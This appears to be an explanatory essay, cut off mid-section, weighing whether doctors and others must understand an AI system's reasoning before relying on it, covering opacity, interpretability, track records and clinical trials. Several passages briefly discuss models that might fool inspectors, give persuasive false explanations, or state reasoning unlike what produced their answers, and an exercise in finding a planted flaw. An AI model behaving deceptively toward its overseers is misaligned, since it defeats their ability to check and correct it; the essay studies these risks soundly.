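# Must people understand an AI system's reasoning before relying on its decisions?

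## What it means for a decision to exceed human tracking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to make decisions in medicine, finance, criminal justice and many other fields. Most of the systems at issue are machine-learning models, programs trained on examples instead of given rules written by a programmer. Some use more factors, in more combinations, than a person can follow, and on some tasks they decide better than trained people. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about what people should require before acting on such decisions, and in particular about whether they must understand how the system reached them.

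In the hospital case, an invented example, a hospital runs a system that reads several hundred measurements from each patient, including blood tests, scans, vital signs, past diagnoses and current drugs. For one patient, it recommends a treatment that the doctor in charge would not have chosen. The doctor goes through the chart again and still prefers the other treatment. But the hospital has established a track record for such systems by comparing their past recommendations with what later turned out to be right, and they have been right more often than doctors. The system may have made one of its rarer mistakes, or the doctor may have missed something, and the doctor cannot tell which from the chart. If the system is right, its judgement may be superhuman in the limited sense that it is better than any the people who must use it could reach.

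### Factors and interactions

It is tempting to blame the doctor's difficulty on the sheer number of measurements. Number alone is a fairly mild problem. Suppose that a decision depends on twenty yes/no factors, and that each counts for or against the treatment by a fixed amount, whatever the other nineteen happen to be. The whole rule then fits in one line:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, each w is that factor's weight, and a score above some threshold favours the treatment. Twenty weights fit on a card, and a doctor can compare each one with the textbooks and do the addition by hand. Three hundred factors would need a longer card, but a doctor could still check them the same way.

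Factors interact when the weight of one depends on the value of another. A normal temperature counts against an infection, but it counts for less in a patient on steroids, because steroids can suppress a fever. The size of this reduction may depend on the dose, and the effect of the dose may depend on the patient's age. Each such interaction needs its own term in a description of the rule. Twenty yes/no factors form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. If groups of every size can matter, the only description sure to capture the rule is a table with one entry for each combination of answers, which has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. A doctor who reviewed one entry a minute, day and night, would need about two years. For 300 factors, the number of combinations has 91 digits.

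No working system comes near that ceiling. A hundred thousand patients cover at most a tenth of the million combinations, so a model trained on them that does well on new patients must have learned regularities much more compact than the full table. People might be able to learn those regularities too, and teaching experiments have begun to test this. But even a rule short enough to print on a page can be hard to learn, because it may tie six or seven factors together so tightly that none of them means anything without the rest.

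### How many interacting variables people can process

Psychologists have measured roughly how many interacting variables people can process. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading the kind of data used in the test. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, with an incomplete verbal description that the participant had to complete to match the graph. A two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate depends on a further variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Every variable had only two values. The researchers also compared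 one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about as many words and bars, so that a drop in performance would reflect the interaction and not the amount of reading.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland press release *How much information is too much information?* (2005). In it, Halford recalls a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

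*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022) later reused the task with 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. They first did a warm-up exercise, which was the paper's main interest. Each student then answered two problems of each kind, choosing among four options. On the problems that paired two three-way interactions, 63 students got both right, compared with 50 on the four-way problems. The share of individual answers that were correct fell from about 84% to 72%, where guessing would give 25%, and the average time rose from 51.6 to 64.9 seconds. So four-way interactions are hard for students but far from impossible. The experiment did not test five-way interactions, so the evidence for the collapse at five comes only from the 30 people in the earlier study.

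The exact figure matters less than the kind of limit it describes. Psychologists had long defined mental capacity by the number of items a person can hold in mind. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed defining it by the complexity of the relations among items. Estimates of the number of items are close but do not agree. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* partly attributes a dispute between estimates of four and seven to whether researchers count only pieces of information or also the mental operations people perform on them.

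People can also work around the limit by chunking, which means treating several variables as one, or by splitting a problem into steps. A doctor who sees low blood pressure, a racing pulse and cold skin thinks of them together as "shock". Halford's problems deliberately prevented both strategies by requiring people to consider every variable together with the others. The experiment therefore shows a limit on how much a person can relate in a single unaided step, but not on what someone could work out over a month with paper, a computer and better concepts. However, a doctor with a sick patient doesn't have a month, and chunking fails when the best treatment depends on differences within the chunk.

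Halford's practical worry was what overloaded people do next. Some cannot proceed. Others fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and may then decide wrongly, which the University of Queensland release presents as the more serious case. This is most likely under time pressure and with unusual combinations of circumstances, as in much of hospital medicine. A doctor's sense of having followed a complicated recommendation is therefore weak evidence of having followed it, because the doctor may have followed a simpler version.

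### Opacity

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations before the current generation of AI. Most later discussion starts from the definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys considered most simulations essentially opaque because they perform too many computations, too fast, for any person or group to reproduce. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he called the anthropocentric predicament.

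San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the weaker grade of opacity depends on what a person happens to know, so it can lift. A nurse may find a ventilator's alarm settings baffling in the first week and obvious by the tenth. No amount of study fully removes essential opacity, in which no person can follow the relevant steps. Used without qualification, "opacity" here means this stronger condition. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds time to the definition, so that a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey the steps soon enough to use them. By that standard, a process that a research team could reconstruct in a year is still opaque to a doctor who needs to use it sooner.

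Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that the word "elements" is a weakness in Humphreys's definition. If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, a scientist can inspect the output of each, so the process no longer looks opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. One repair, from Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek, is to call a computation opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is true of simulations but still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems the better account for the hospital case, because the doctor does not want to check several million multiplications and would learn nothing about the patient by doing so.

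Some AI systems are opaque for reasons other than exceeding what humans can track. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy, from a lack of technical training, and from the scale and character of machine learning. A court order could end the first kind and a course of study could end the second, but a doctor with the training and full access to the code would still face the third.

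### What there is to understand

A doctor who asks why the system recommended a treatment might want to know how the model works internally, including its learned numbers and the operations that turn measurements into a recommendation. The doctor might instead want to know which measurements, or combinations of them, produced the recommendation for this patient, and what change in them would have reversed it. Or the doctor might be asking about the disease and the drug, and why patients with this pattern of measurements do better on one treatment than on another.

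A person can have any of these without the others. The engineer who built the model can describe its design and training but know nothing about livers. The doctor might learn that low sodium together with an irregular heartbeat tipped the recommendation, without knowing how the model computes anything or why that pairing matters in the body. People are used to understanding each other this way. A junior doctor can fully grasp a senior colleague's reasons while knowing nothing about the colleague's neurons. Laboratory researchers could work out the biology of the pairing without examining the model.

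The three kinds of knowledge also have different uses. Knowing the reasons helps the doctor catch a particular error, such as a recommendation that depended on a reading from a sensor the ward knows to be faulty. Knowing the subject matter also helps the doctor with the next patient, even when the system is down. Knowing the mechanism is most useful to the people who must predict how the model will behave with patients unlike those in its training data. A demand that people "understand the system" can therefore be modest or nearly impossible to meet, depending on which kinds of knowledge it covers.

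### Verification, reliance and trust

Verifying a decision means establishing that it is right, which can be done without understanding the reasoning behind it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects skin cancer in images. Physicians can often verify its output but cannot explain how the algorithm reached it. A laboratory can examine the tissue and determine whether the mole was malignant without knowing how the software works. Understanding the reasoning also does not guarantee that a decision is right, since a person can follow every step of an argument and still reach a wrong conclusion if a premise is false. Verification is harder in the hospital case than in the skin-cancer case, because the patient receives one treatment and nobody observes what the other would have done.

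Reliance is acting on the system's decision. Trust adds what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor", which philosophers have variously identified as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. People are disappointed when a lamp or car they rely on fails, but they can reasonably feel betrayed and ask for an apology when a physician they trust does not act in their interest. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this full sense, and some say the trust is placed in the people who design it. Trusting someone is also poor evidence that they deserve it. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman who was convicted of fraud after practising as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications, and her patients very probably trusted her.

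The doctor's immediate question is whether to rely on the system and give this patient the recommended treatment. This is harder than usual because the doctor's own reasoning is against it. If the system had agreed with the doctor, relying on it would not have meant going against their own judgement. Here, unless the doctor can verify the recommendation or comes to see the case differently, accepting it means deference, which is adopting a judgement because it is the system's, even against one's own reasoning.

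The main positions differ on what the doctor should do. Those who put understanding first say the doctor should not give the recommended treatment until the system has explained enough of its reasoning for the doctor to see why the treatment suits this patient. Those who rely on track records, some of whom build on a theory of justification called computational reliabilism, say the doctor should give the treatment if such systems have done better than doctors on patients like this one, even if the doctor cannot understand the reasoning. A third group says the doctor should check the recommendation itself, using further tests, independent opinions or other relevant evidence, and act on the result.

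## The case for understanding before reliance

People who put understanding first can accept that the system in the hospital case has a good track record. Their argument is about what such a record leaves out:

1. A track record covers only cases that somebody has already scored.
2. A system can score perfectly on the wrong objective.
3. Only someone who understands the system's reasoning can spot the case where it fails.
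4. A system that decides better than people can teach them what it knows.
5. So the system should teach its users first, and they should rely on it only afterwards.

The conclusion also assumes that waiting to learn from the system does more good than harm. Doctors might be able to learn from a system and still do more good by following it from the start. Most defenders of the view also need only part of the argument. Some want researchers to study the system rather than take lessons from it, and others want to replace it with a simpler one.

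### What the record leaves out

Premise 1, that a record covers only scored cases, is true almost by definition. It becomes worrying under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was tested on. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple calculations) that read medical X-rays. Researchers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" on some images, which describes the X-ray machine, not the patient's body. A network can score well this way while the hospital keeps sending the same kinds of patients to the same machines, but its accuracy could drop sharply when the hospital buys new machines.

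Even a model with a perfect score may be unsafe to rely on, because the score may measure the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, and it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real, probably because patients with asthma had received quick and aggressive treatment. The model was right about their risk under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

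### Noticing the failure

Understanding clearly helped in the pneumonia case. The model added up separate contributions from each factor and from some pairs of factors, so the researchers could look at asthma's contribution and see that something was wrong.

According to Rudin, understanding a system also helps people combine its output with information it lacks. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges have to weigh separately, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who could see what went into the score would know what to add. Similarly, a doctor who has just learned that a patient stopped taking a drug last week needs to know whether the recommendation depended on that drug.

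The word "only" in premise 3 is still too strong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good when it was dangerously bad. Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn why. They still noticed the failure because other models disagreed and people found ash on their cars, but by the time Californians saw the ash, they had been breathing the smoke. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more controlled case. One team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model produces its outputs. This suggests that the tools help, but not that they are the only way to find flaws. A more defensible premise is that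 understanding catches some failures that other checks miss or catch too late.

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) makes the best-known argument for something close to the view that people must understand an AI system's reasoning before relying on it. Wentworth doubts that people can hand over to AI the work of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Wentworth expects people to end up like this client when they outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. They won't know what to ask for or which requests make sense, and they won't be able to tell an expert from a confident fraud. They usually won't notice that they have failed, so they won't be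 able to improve by trial and error.

One of Wentworth's examples is also a problem for the simple view that people should understand an AI system before relying on it. A boss asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. The colleague understood the mechanism, but neither of them realised it meant that the answer wasn't a judgement about the plan.

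Critics replied that this argument goes too far, because clients often judge products they could not build. A head of government who knows nothing about rockets can see whether astronauts have landed on the moon, and a standard trial can show that a vaccine works. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but can much more easily check a possible bug that a model points out. Wentworth answered that outsourcing mostly succeeds where the product is standardised and experts can catch each other's mistakes. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces Wentworth's wide disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to one question, whether checking is generally easy. A commenter on that post suspects that the intuition that checking is easy comes from computer scientists who study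 problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Both sides seem right about different tasks. A hospital can track thousands of patients to see whether more recover with an AI system, even if nobody there could have built the system. But a doctor looking at a single recommendation can't tell whether it is the better one, and someone reading an AI's plan for controlling future AI systems may not see any results until it is too late. Similarly, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about automating the parts of this research that resemble other sciences, but more worried about the parts that resemble philosophy, where evaluation is harder. So Wentworth's argument supports premise 3 best when the client can't tell good results from bad ones.

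### Whether a better decider can teach

The argument depends most on premise 4. If the system cannot teach, requiring it to teach people before they rely on it amounts to a ban. Premise 4 is also the weakest premise, because a system can decide well without explaining well. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Similarly, a model trained only to predict outcomes has not been trained to explain anything.

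Some of what a model has learned may never have been put into words. In *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors record their diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected, and programmers document their finished tools but not how they fixed them. Models pick up such habits of reasoning, good and bad, from the traces people leave. Users have nothing to check these habits against because no textbook contains them.

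Even if the system can put its knowledge into words, the lesson has to be short enough to learn. A shortened lesson is in effect a simpler model, which must differ from the original on some cases. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves how much this can matter. Suppose the error rates of a system and a simplified explanation of it differ by at most 1 percentage point on past patients, but in one group of patients, people who follow the explanation go wrong 50 points more often than the system does. If a fifth of future patients come from that group and the rest resemble past patients, the explanation's error rate will be at least 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 points higher than the system's. (The figures are invented, but the formula is Li's.) So a lesson, like a track record, can hold up on earlier cases and fail when the mix of cases changes.

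Li's experiments are more encouraging. One language model writes explanations, a second makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions do not fit. On customer, clinical and video-streaming data, this workflow predicted better than leading methods that gave no explanations, so explaining need not make decisions worse. But the explanations were used by another language model, which can apply a long list of conditions without tiring or losing its place, and a doctor on a ward round may get much less from them.

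An AI system that can teach can also persuade, because both skills involve changing what a listener believes and both improve with knowledge of what the listener already finds convincing. If developers reward a system when users say they understand, it can earn the same reward for an appealing false explanation as for a true one. Tests can distinguish the two if users have to decide new cases alone and somebody knows the right answers. Researchers have begun to run such tests, including one in which chess grandmasters studied ideas from the program AlphaZero. A proposal called agentic interpretability would have models actively teach their users. True and false explanations are harder to tell apart when nobody knows the right answers. A later review of Wentworth's post raises the question of how people could know that training an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible carries over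 to questions on which they are amateurs. The worry has some basis, since language models' stated reasoning often does not match what produced their answers.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah has proposed that people learn from an AI system by inspecting it, instead of having it teach them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes the proposal, based on conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Under this approach, which Olah calls microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict some body of data but don't let it act in the world. They inspect its internals to find out what it has learned, and people then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Applied to Google Translate, the approach would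 give people the knowledge of language implicit in the program instead of a translation.

In the hospital case, researchers might look inside the model and find a link between low sodium, an irregular heartbeat and a bad response to a certain drug. They could test the link in the laboratory and publish it, and the doctor would treat it like any other medical finding. Premise 4 is then easier to accept, because the model does not have to explain anything and nobody has trained it to be convincing. That advantage disappears if developers train models to look good under inspection. Hubinger quotes a warning from an earlier article by Olah and coauthors that this "may lead to the model fooling us".

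According to Hubinger, Olah concedes that microscope AI is unlikely to be competitive, because systems that act directly will probably be more useful to whoever runs them. Olah therefore puts more hope in using the same tools to audit systems before release. Similarly, a hospital that waits for researchers to understand a model's findings would fall behind one that follows the model's recommendations.

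The proposal may also work least well for superhuman judgement. Olah hopes to translate neural networks into code that people can read, but says the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to millions of lines. People could read any part of it, but nobody could keep the whole in mind. Olah also expects models' concepts to get clearer as models improve, up to about human-level performance, and then to become precise but alien. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Olah says these alien concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them, but harder and harder to understand.

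In a review, Daniel Filan discusses the game of Go as an early test of whether people can learn by looking inside AI programs. When Filan wrote, Go programs stronger than any person had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs, but Filan could not tell whether the method had failed or few people had tried it.

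### Replacing the opaque model

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model in her sense has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so that people can follow what it actually computes. At least for data with meaningful factors such as age or blood pressure, she rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that such models must be less accurate.

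Several models usually fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to follow.

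Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set of models that perform about equally well should often be large. When outcomes are noisy, patients who look identical in the data often fare differently, so no model can predict their outcomes very well. Complicated models then tend to fit random patterns in the data and do worse on new cases. This leads analysts to use simpler families of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. Simple models can also approximate complicated ones, so a large enough cluster of good complicated models will usually have a good simple one close by.

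Finding it is a separate problem. One method searches for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

When the penalty for each rule, λ, is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. Rudin reports a model with three rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also leads to more data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

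This comparison doesn't show that a short list of rules can replace a system that outperforms people by using many interactions. COMPAS did no better than three rules, and Rudin notes that it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret and that it would probably be interpretable if published. Her work on electrical failures in New York is more relevant because she compared simple and complex models on the same data. Their performance differed by at most 1%, and the simple models let engineers spot problems in the data, which led to better predictions.

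Other comparisons have found that interpretable models perform worse, though often only slightly. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compared an interpretable model of hospital patients' risk of falling with an opaque one. The opaque model scored higher, but the interpretable one was still clearly better than the tool in use. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. Good simple models can also be hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On tasks that sort cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and methods explicitly designed to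 produce very compact models took much longer to train.

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Pictures have little noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so simple models are less competitive there, and neural networks dominate work with images and language. The system in the hospital case handles both kinds of problem. It predicts whether a patient will respond to a drug, which is noisy, but it also reads scans. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with typical heads or feathers from their training data. These networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from.

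*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language. Its model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and its outputs pass partly through a layer of labelled concepts. The model's average benchmark score came within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. As the models were scaled up, the performance lost to interpretability stayed small and roughly constant, and the concepts became cleaner, which fits the rising part of Olah's predicted curve. But the library has more than 33,000 concepts, and part of each prediction bypasses them, so a user who can trace a particular answer still can't survey the whole model.

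*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions and that there is "often no excuse" for black boxes. Rudin suggested a more cautious rule in 2018, which would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule would let the hospital use its system if it is more accurate than every interpretable alternative. Her argument therefore helps mainly by making such hard cases rarer. If a simple model matches the system, doctors can learn from a card what the system has learned, but she gives no reason to think they can when no simple model does.

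### How much understanding, and whose

The requirement to understand can cover every decision or only the system's general policy, meaning how it usually turns measurements into recommendations. It can apply to every user or only to some experts who act on behalf of the rest.

In the strongest version, every doctor understands every recommendation. This fits premise 3 best, because the doctor at the bedside knows about the discontinued drug or the faulty sensor. It is also the hardest version to achieve, because doctors are short of time and people can process only so many interacting variables. Wentworth's argument supports the less demanding claim that a client with somewhat more understanding usually does better than one with less, even if neither is an expert.

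Amodei defends a version of this view that relies on experts. He calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work, but this does not require every user to understand them. He hopes specialists will be able to give a model a check-up, like a brain scan, that is likely to reveal tendencies such as deception. When he wrote this in 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found about 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model and thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

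Liu and colleagues propose a middle option, in which a system would write out a pattern of reasoning as a separate document, with its claims, evidence and limits. An expert would check the document once, and later users would see who had approved it.

These versions are much less demanding, but everyone except the experts is still deferring, now to people instead of the AI system. That may be acceptable, since patients already defer to pharmacologists they have never met. However, the hospital then needs evidence that the experts are good at understanding AI systems, and the obvious evidence is their track record. The experts also have to turn what they know into advice a doctor can use, such as a warning not to trust the system on images from portable machines.

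### The regress objection

Durán and Jongsma argue that demanding transparency only moves the problem. Suppose a hospital wants to understand an opaque algorithm A and buys an explanation tool P that produces heatmaps or decision trees. A doctor there believes that A works as P shows. But P is an algorithm too, and it might leave out important variables or group patients misleadingly. To trust P, the doctor would have to see how P works, which would take another tool, and so on.

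This is a serious problem for explanations added to an opaque model after training. Rudin makes the related argument that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. But the objection does not apply to her own proposal, because when the model is three rules on a card, the rules are the computation and there is no separate tool to distrust.

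Where a separate tool is unavoidable, people can test it without understanding it. If P implies that low sodium tipped the recommendation, an engineer can raise the sodium value in the record and see whether A's answer changes. Olah's team used a harder test in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools. In both tests, people rely on P because it has a good record, which is the kind of reason Durán and Jongsma recommend for relying on A. The regress therefore ends in a track record, though an unusually good one, because engineers can query A as often as they like and see at once whether P was right, while a hospital gets only one outcome per patient.

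The objection is even weaker when people have successfully learned something from the tool. Once a doctor has learned from an opaque tool that low sodium with an irregular heartbeat predicts trouble, and laboratory studies have confirmed it, the tool's opacity no longer matters. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as one of several indicators that an algorithm is reliable. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their theory does not require it.

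### The cost of waiting

If the system is already better than doctors, patients treated the old way while the doctors learn are worse off on average. Durán and Jongsma make a similar objection when they say that restricting medicine to supposedly transparent algorithms defeats much of the purpose of using AI there. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital sees 1,000 relevant patients a year, and that doctors choose the better treatment for 80% of them and the system for 85%. A year's delay then gives 50 more patients the worse treatment.

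Against this, the delay may uncover a hidden flaw. It is worth it if

p × q × H > 50

where p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, q is the chance that a year of study would find it, and H is the number of patients the flaw would otherwise harm before somebody noticed. If p is 10% and q is 50%, H has to exceed 1,000, a full year's patients. Using the system in more hospitals does not change the comparison much, since it raises the cost of delay along with the possible harm.

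Defenders of understanding first can reply that the 50 patients are an estimate from the track record, and if the record does not carry over to this hospital, the true number could be zero or less. Where Rudin is right that an equally accurate interpretable model exists, the hospital can use it without losing accuracy. The hospital can also start with patients who closely resemble those in the record while researchers study the system, although this gives up the claim that understanding must come first.

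The case for understanding a system first is stronger when nobody could correct a mistake after noticing it. A hospital can withdraw a flawed system, so H has a limit. Amodei worries about systems so autonomous, and so central to the economy and national security, that H may have no limit. Even he does not propose that everyone stop until researchers understand them. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI, and wants export controls on advanced chips so that democracies can gain a lead of a year or two and use part of it to let interpretability catch up.

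## The case for trust based on a track record

Defenders of track records think the hospital can rely on its system even if nobody ever learns how it works. They think relying on a process is justified by its being usually right. Doctors already prescribe drugs without being able to explain how they work and use scanners without having studied the physics, and patients follow doctors' advice without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If the system has chosen the better treatment more often than doctors have for patients like this one, a doctor who overrules it for lack of an explanation makes the patient more likely to get the worse treatment.

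### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Both practices were reasonable because patients got better. Plausible explanations have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped it early because these people were getting lung cancer and dying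 more often than the comparison group.

London thinks explanations are useful in some fields. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so a careful test of whether a treatment works is usually better evidence than an account of why it should. London adds that doctors' judgement is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often cannot say exactly how, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. Researchers can at least run software on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes.

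London also discusses the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London takes it to show that hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have validated it, rather than that models must be interpretable. London also wants trials comparing a system with existing care before hospitals adopt it, and audits afterwards. This seems right, but somebody still had to notice that predicting deaths was a different task from deciding who could go home, and the researchers noticed by reading the model.

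The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, while the hospital's system gives different advice to different patients. Its advice could therefore be good on average but bad for some groups.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if nothing makes up for their lower accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends the preference by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate system does little good if doctors ignore it. But this argument concerns what doctors will accept, and a hospital might also address their reluctance by showing them the system's track record.

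### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the doctor's dilemma for decades. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The formula did at least as well in every study. By 1996, when Meehl wrote a new preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies. No more than 5% favoured the experts, and in many of the others the experts and the formula did about equally well.

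A 1966 review found no evidence that clinicians predicted better than formulas, even when it included studies in which the clinicians could use material that the formula lacked, such as interviews. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that weighted sums often predicted better than experts even when the researchers picked the weights at random, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing the relevant factors but bad at combining them.

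These studies are strong evidence for comparing a doctor with a formula by their results rather than by how convincing their explanations are. They are weaker evidence for relying on opaque systems, because most of the formulas were sums short enough to fit on a card. Rudin could cite the same research in favour of simple models.

### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows what a good track record for an AI system can look like. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups for breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system sorted the scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

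Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the radiologists in the AI group did not find more cancers simply by flagging more women.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This is a harder test than the detection rate, which screening can also raise by finding slow tumours that would never have caused trouble. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so there were roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant,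 and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes their acknowledgement that the trial was not designed to show that AI-supported screening was better.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group had easier cases. The scoring is also unusually independent of the radiologist's and the software's conclusions, because a missed cancer tends to show up later. But radiologists still read every scan, so the record covers only radiologists working with AI. It does not show what would happen if a doctor followed a recommendation that seemed wrong.

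### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is a theory of when a track record, together with other evidence, justifies believing an opaque system. It builds on process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He later compared this to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's will probably be good too.

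Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in 2018. In their version, the process is a computation and the belief is about its result. If the hospital's system is reliable, the doctor can be justified in believing that the recommended treatment is better, even though nobody can follow the steps of the computation.

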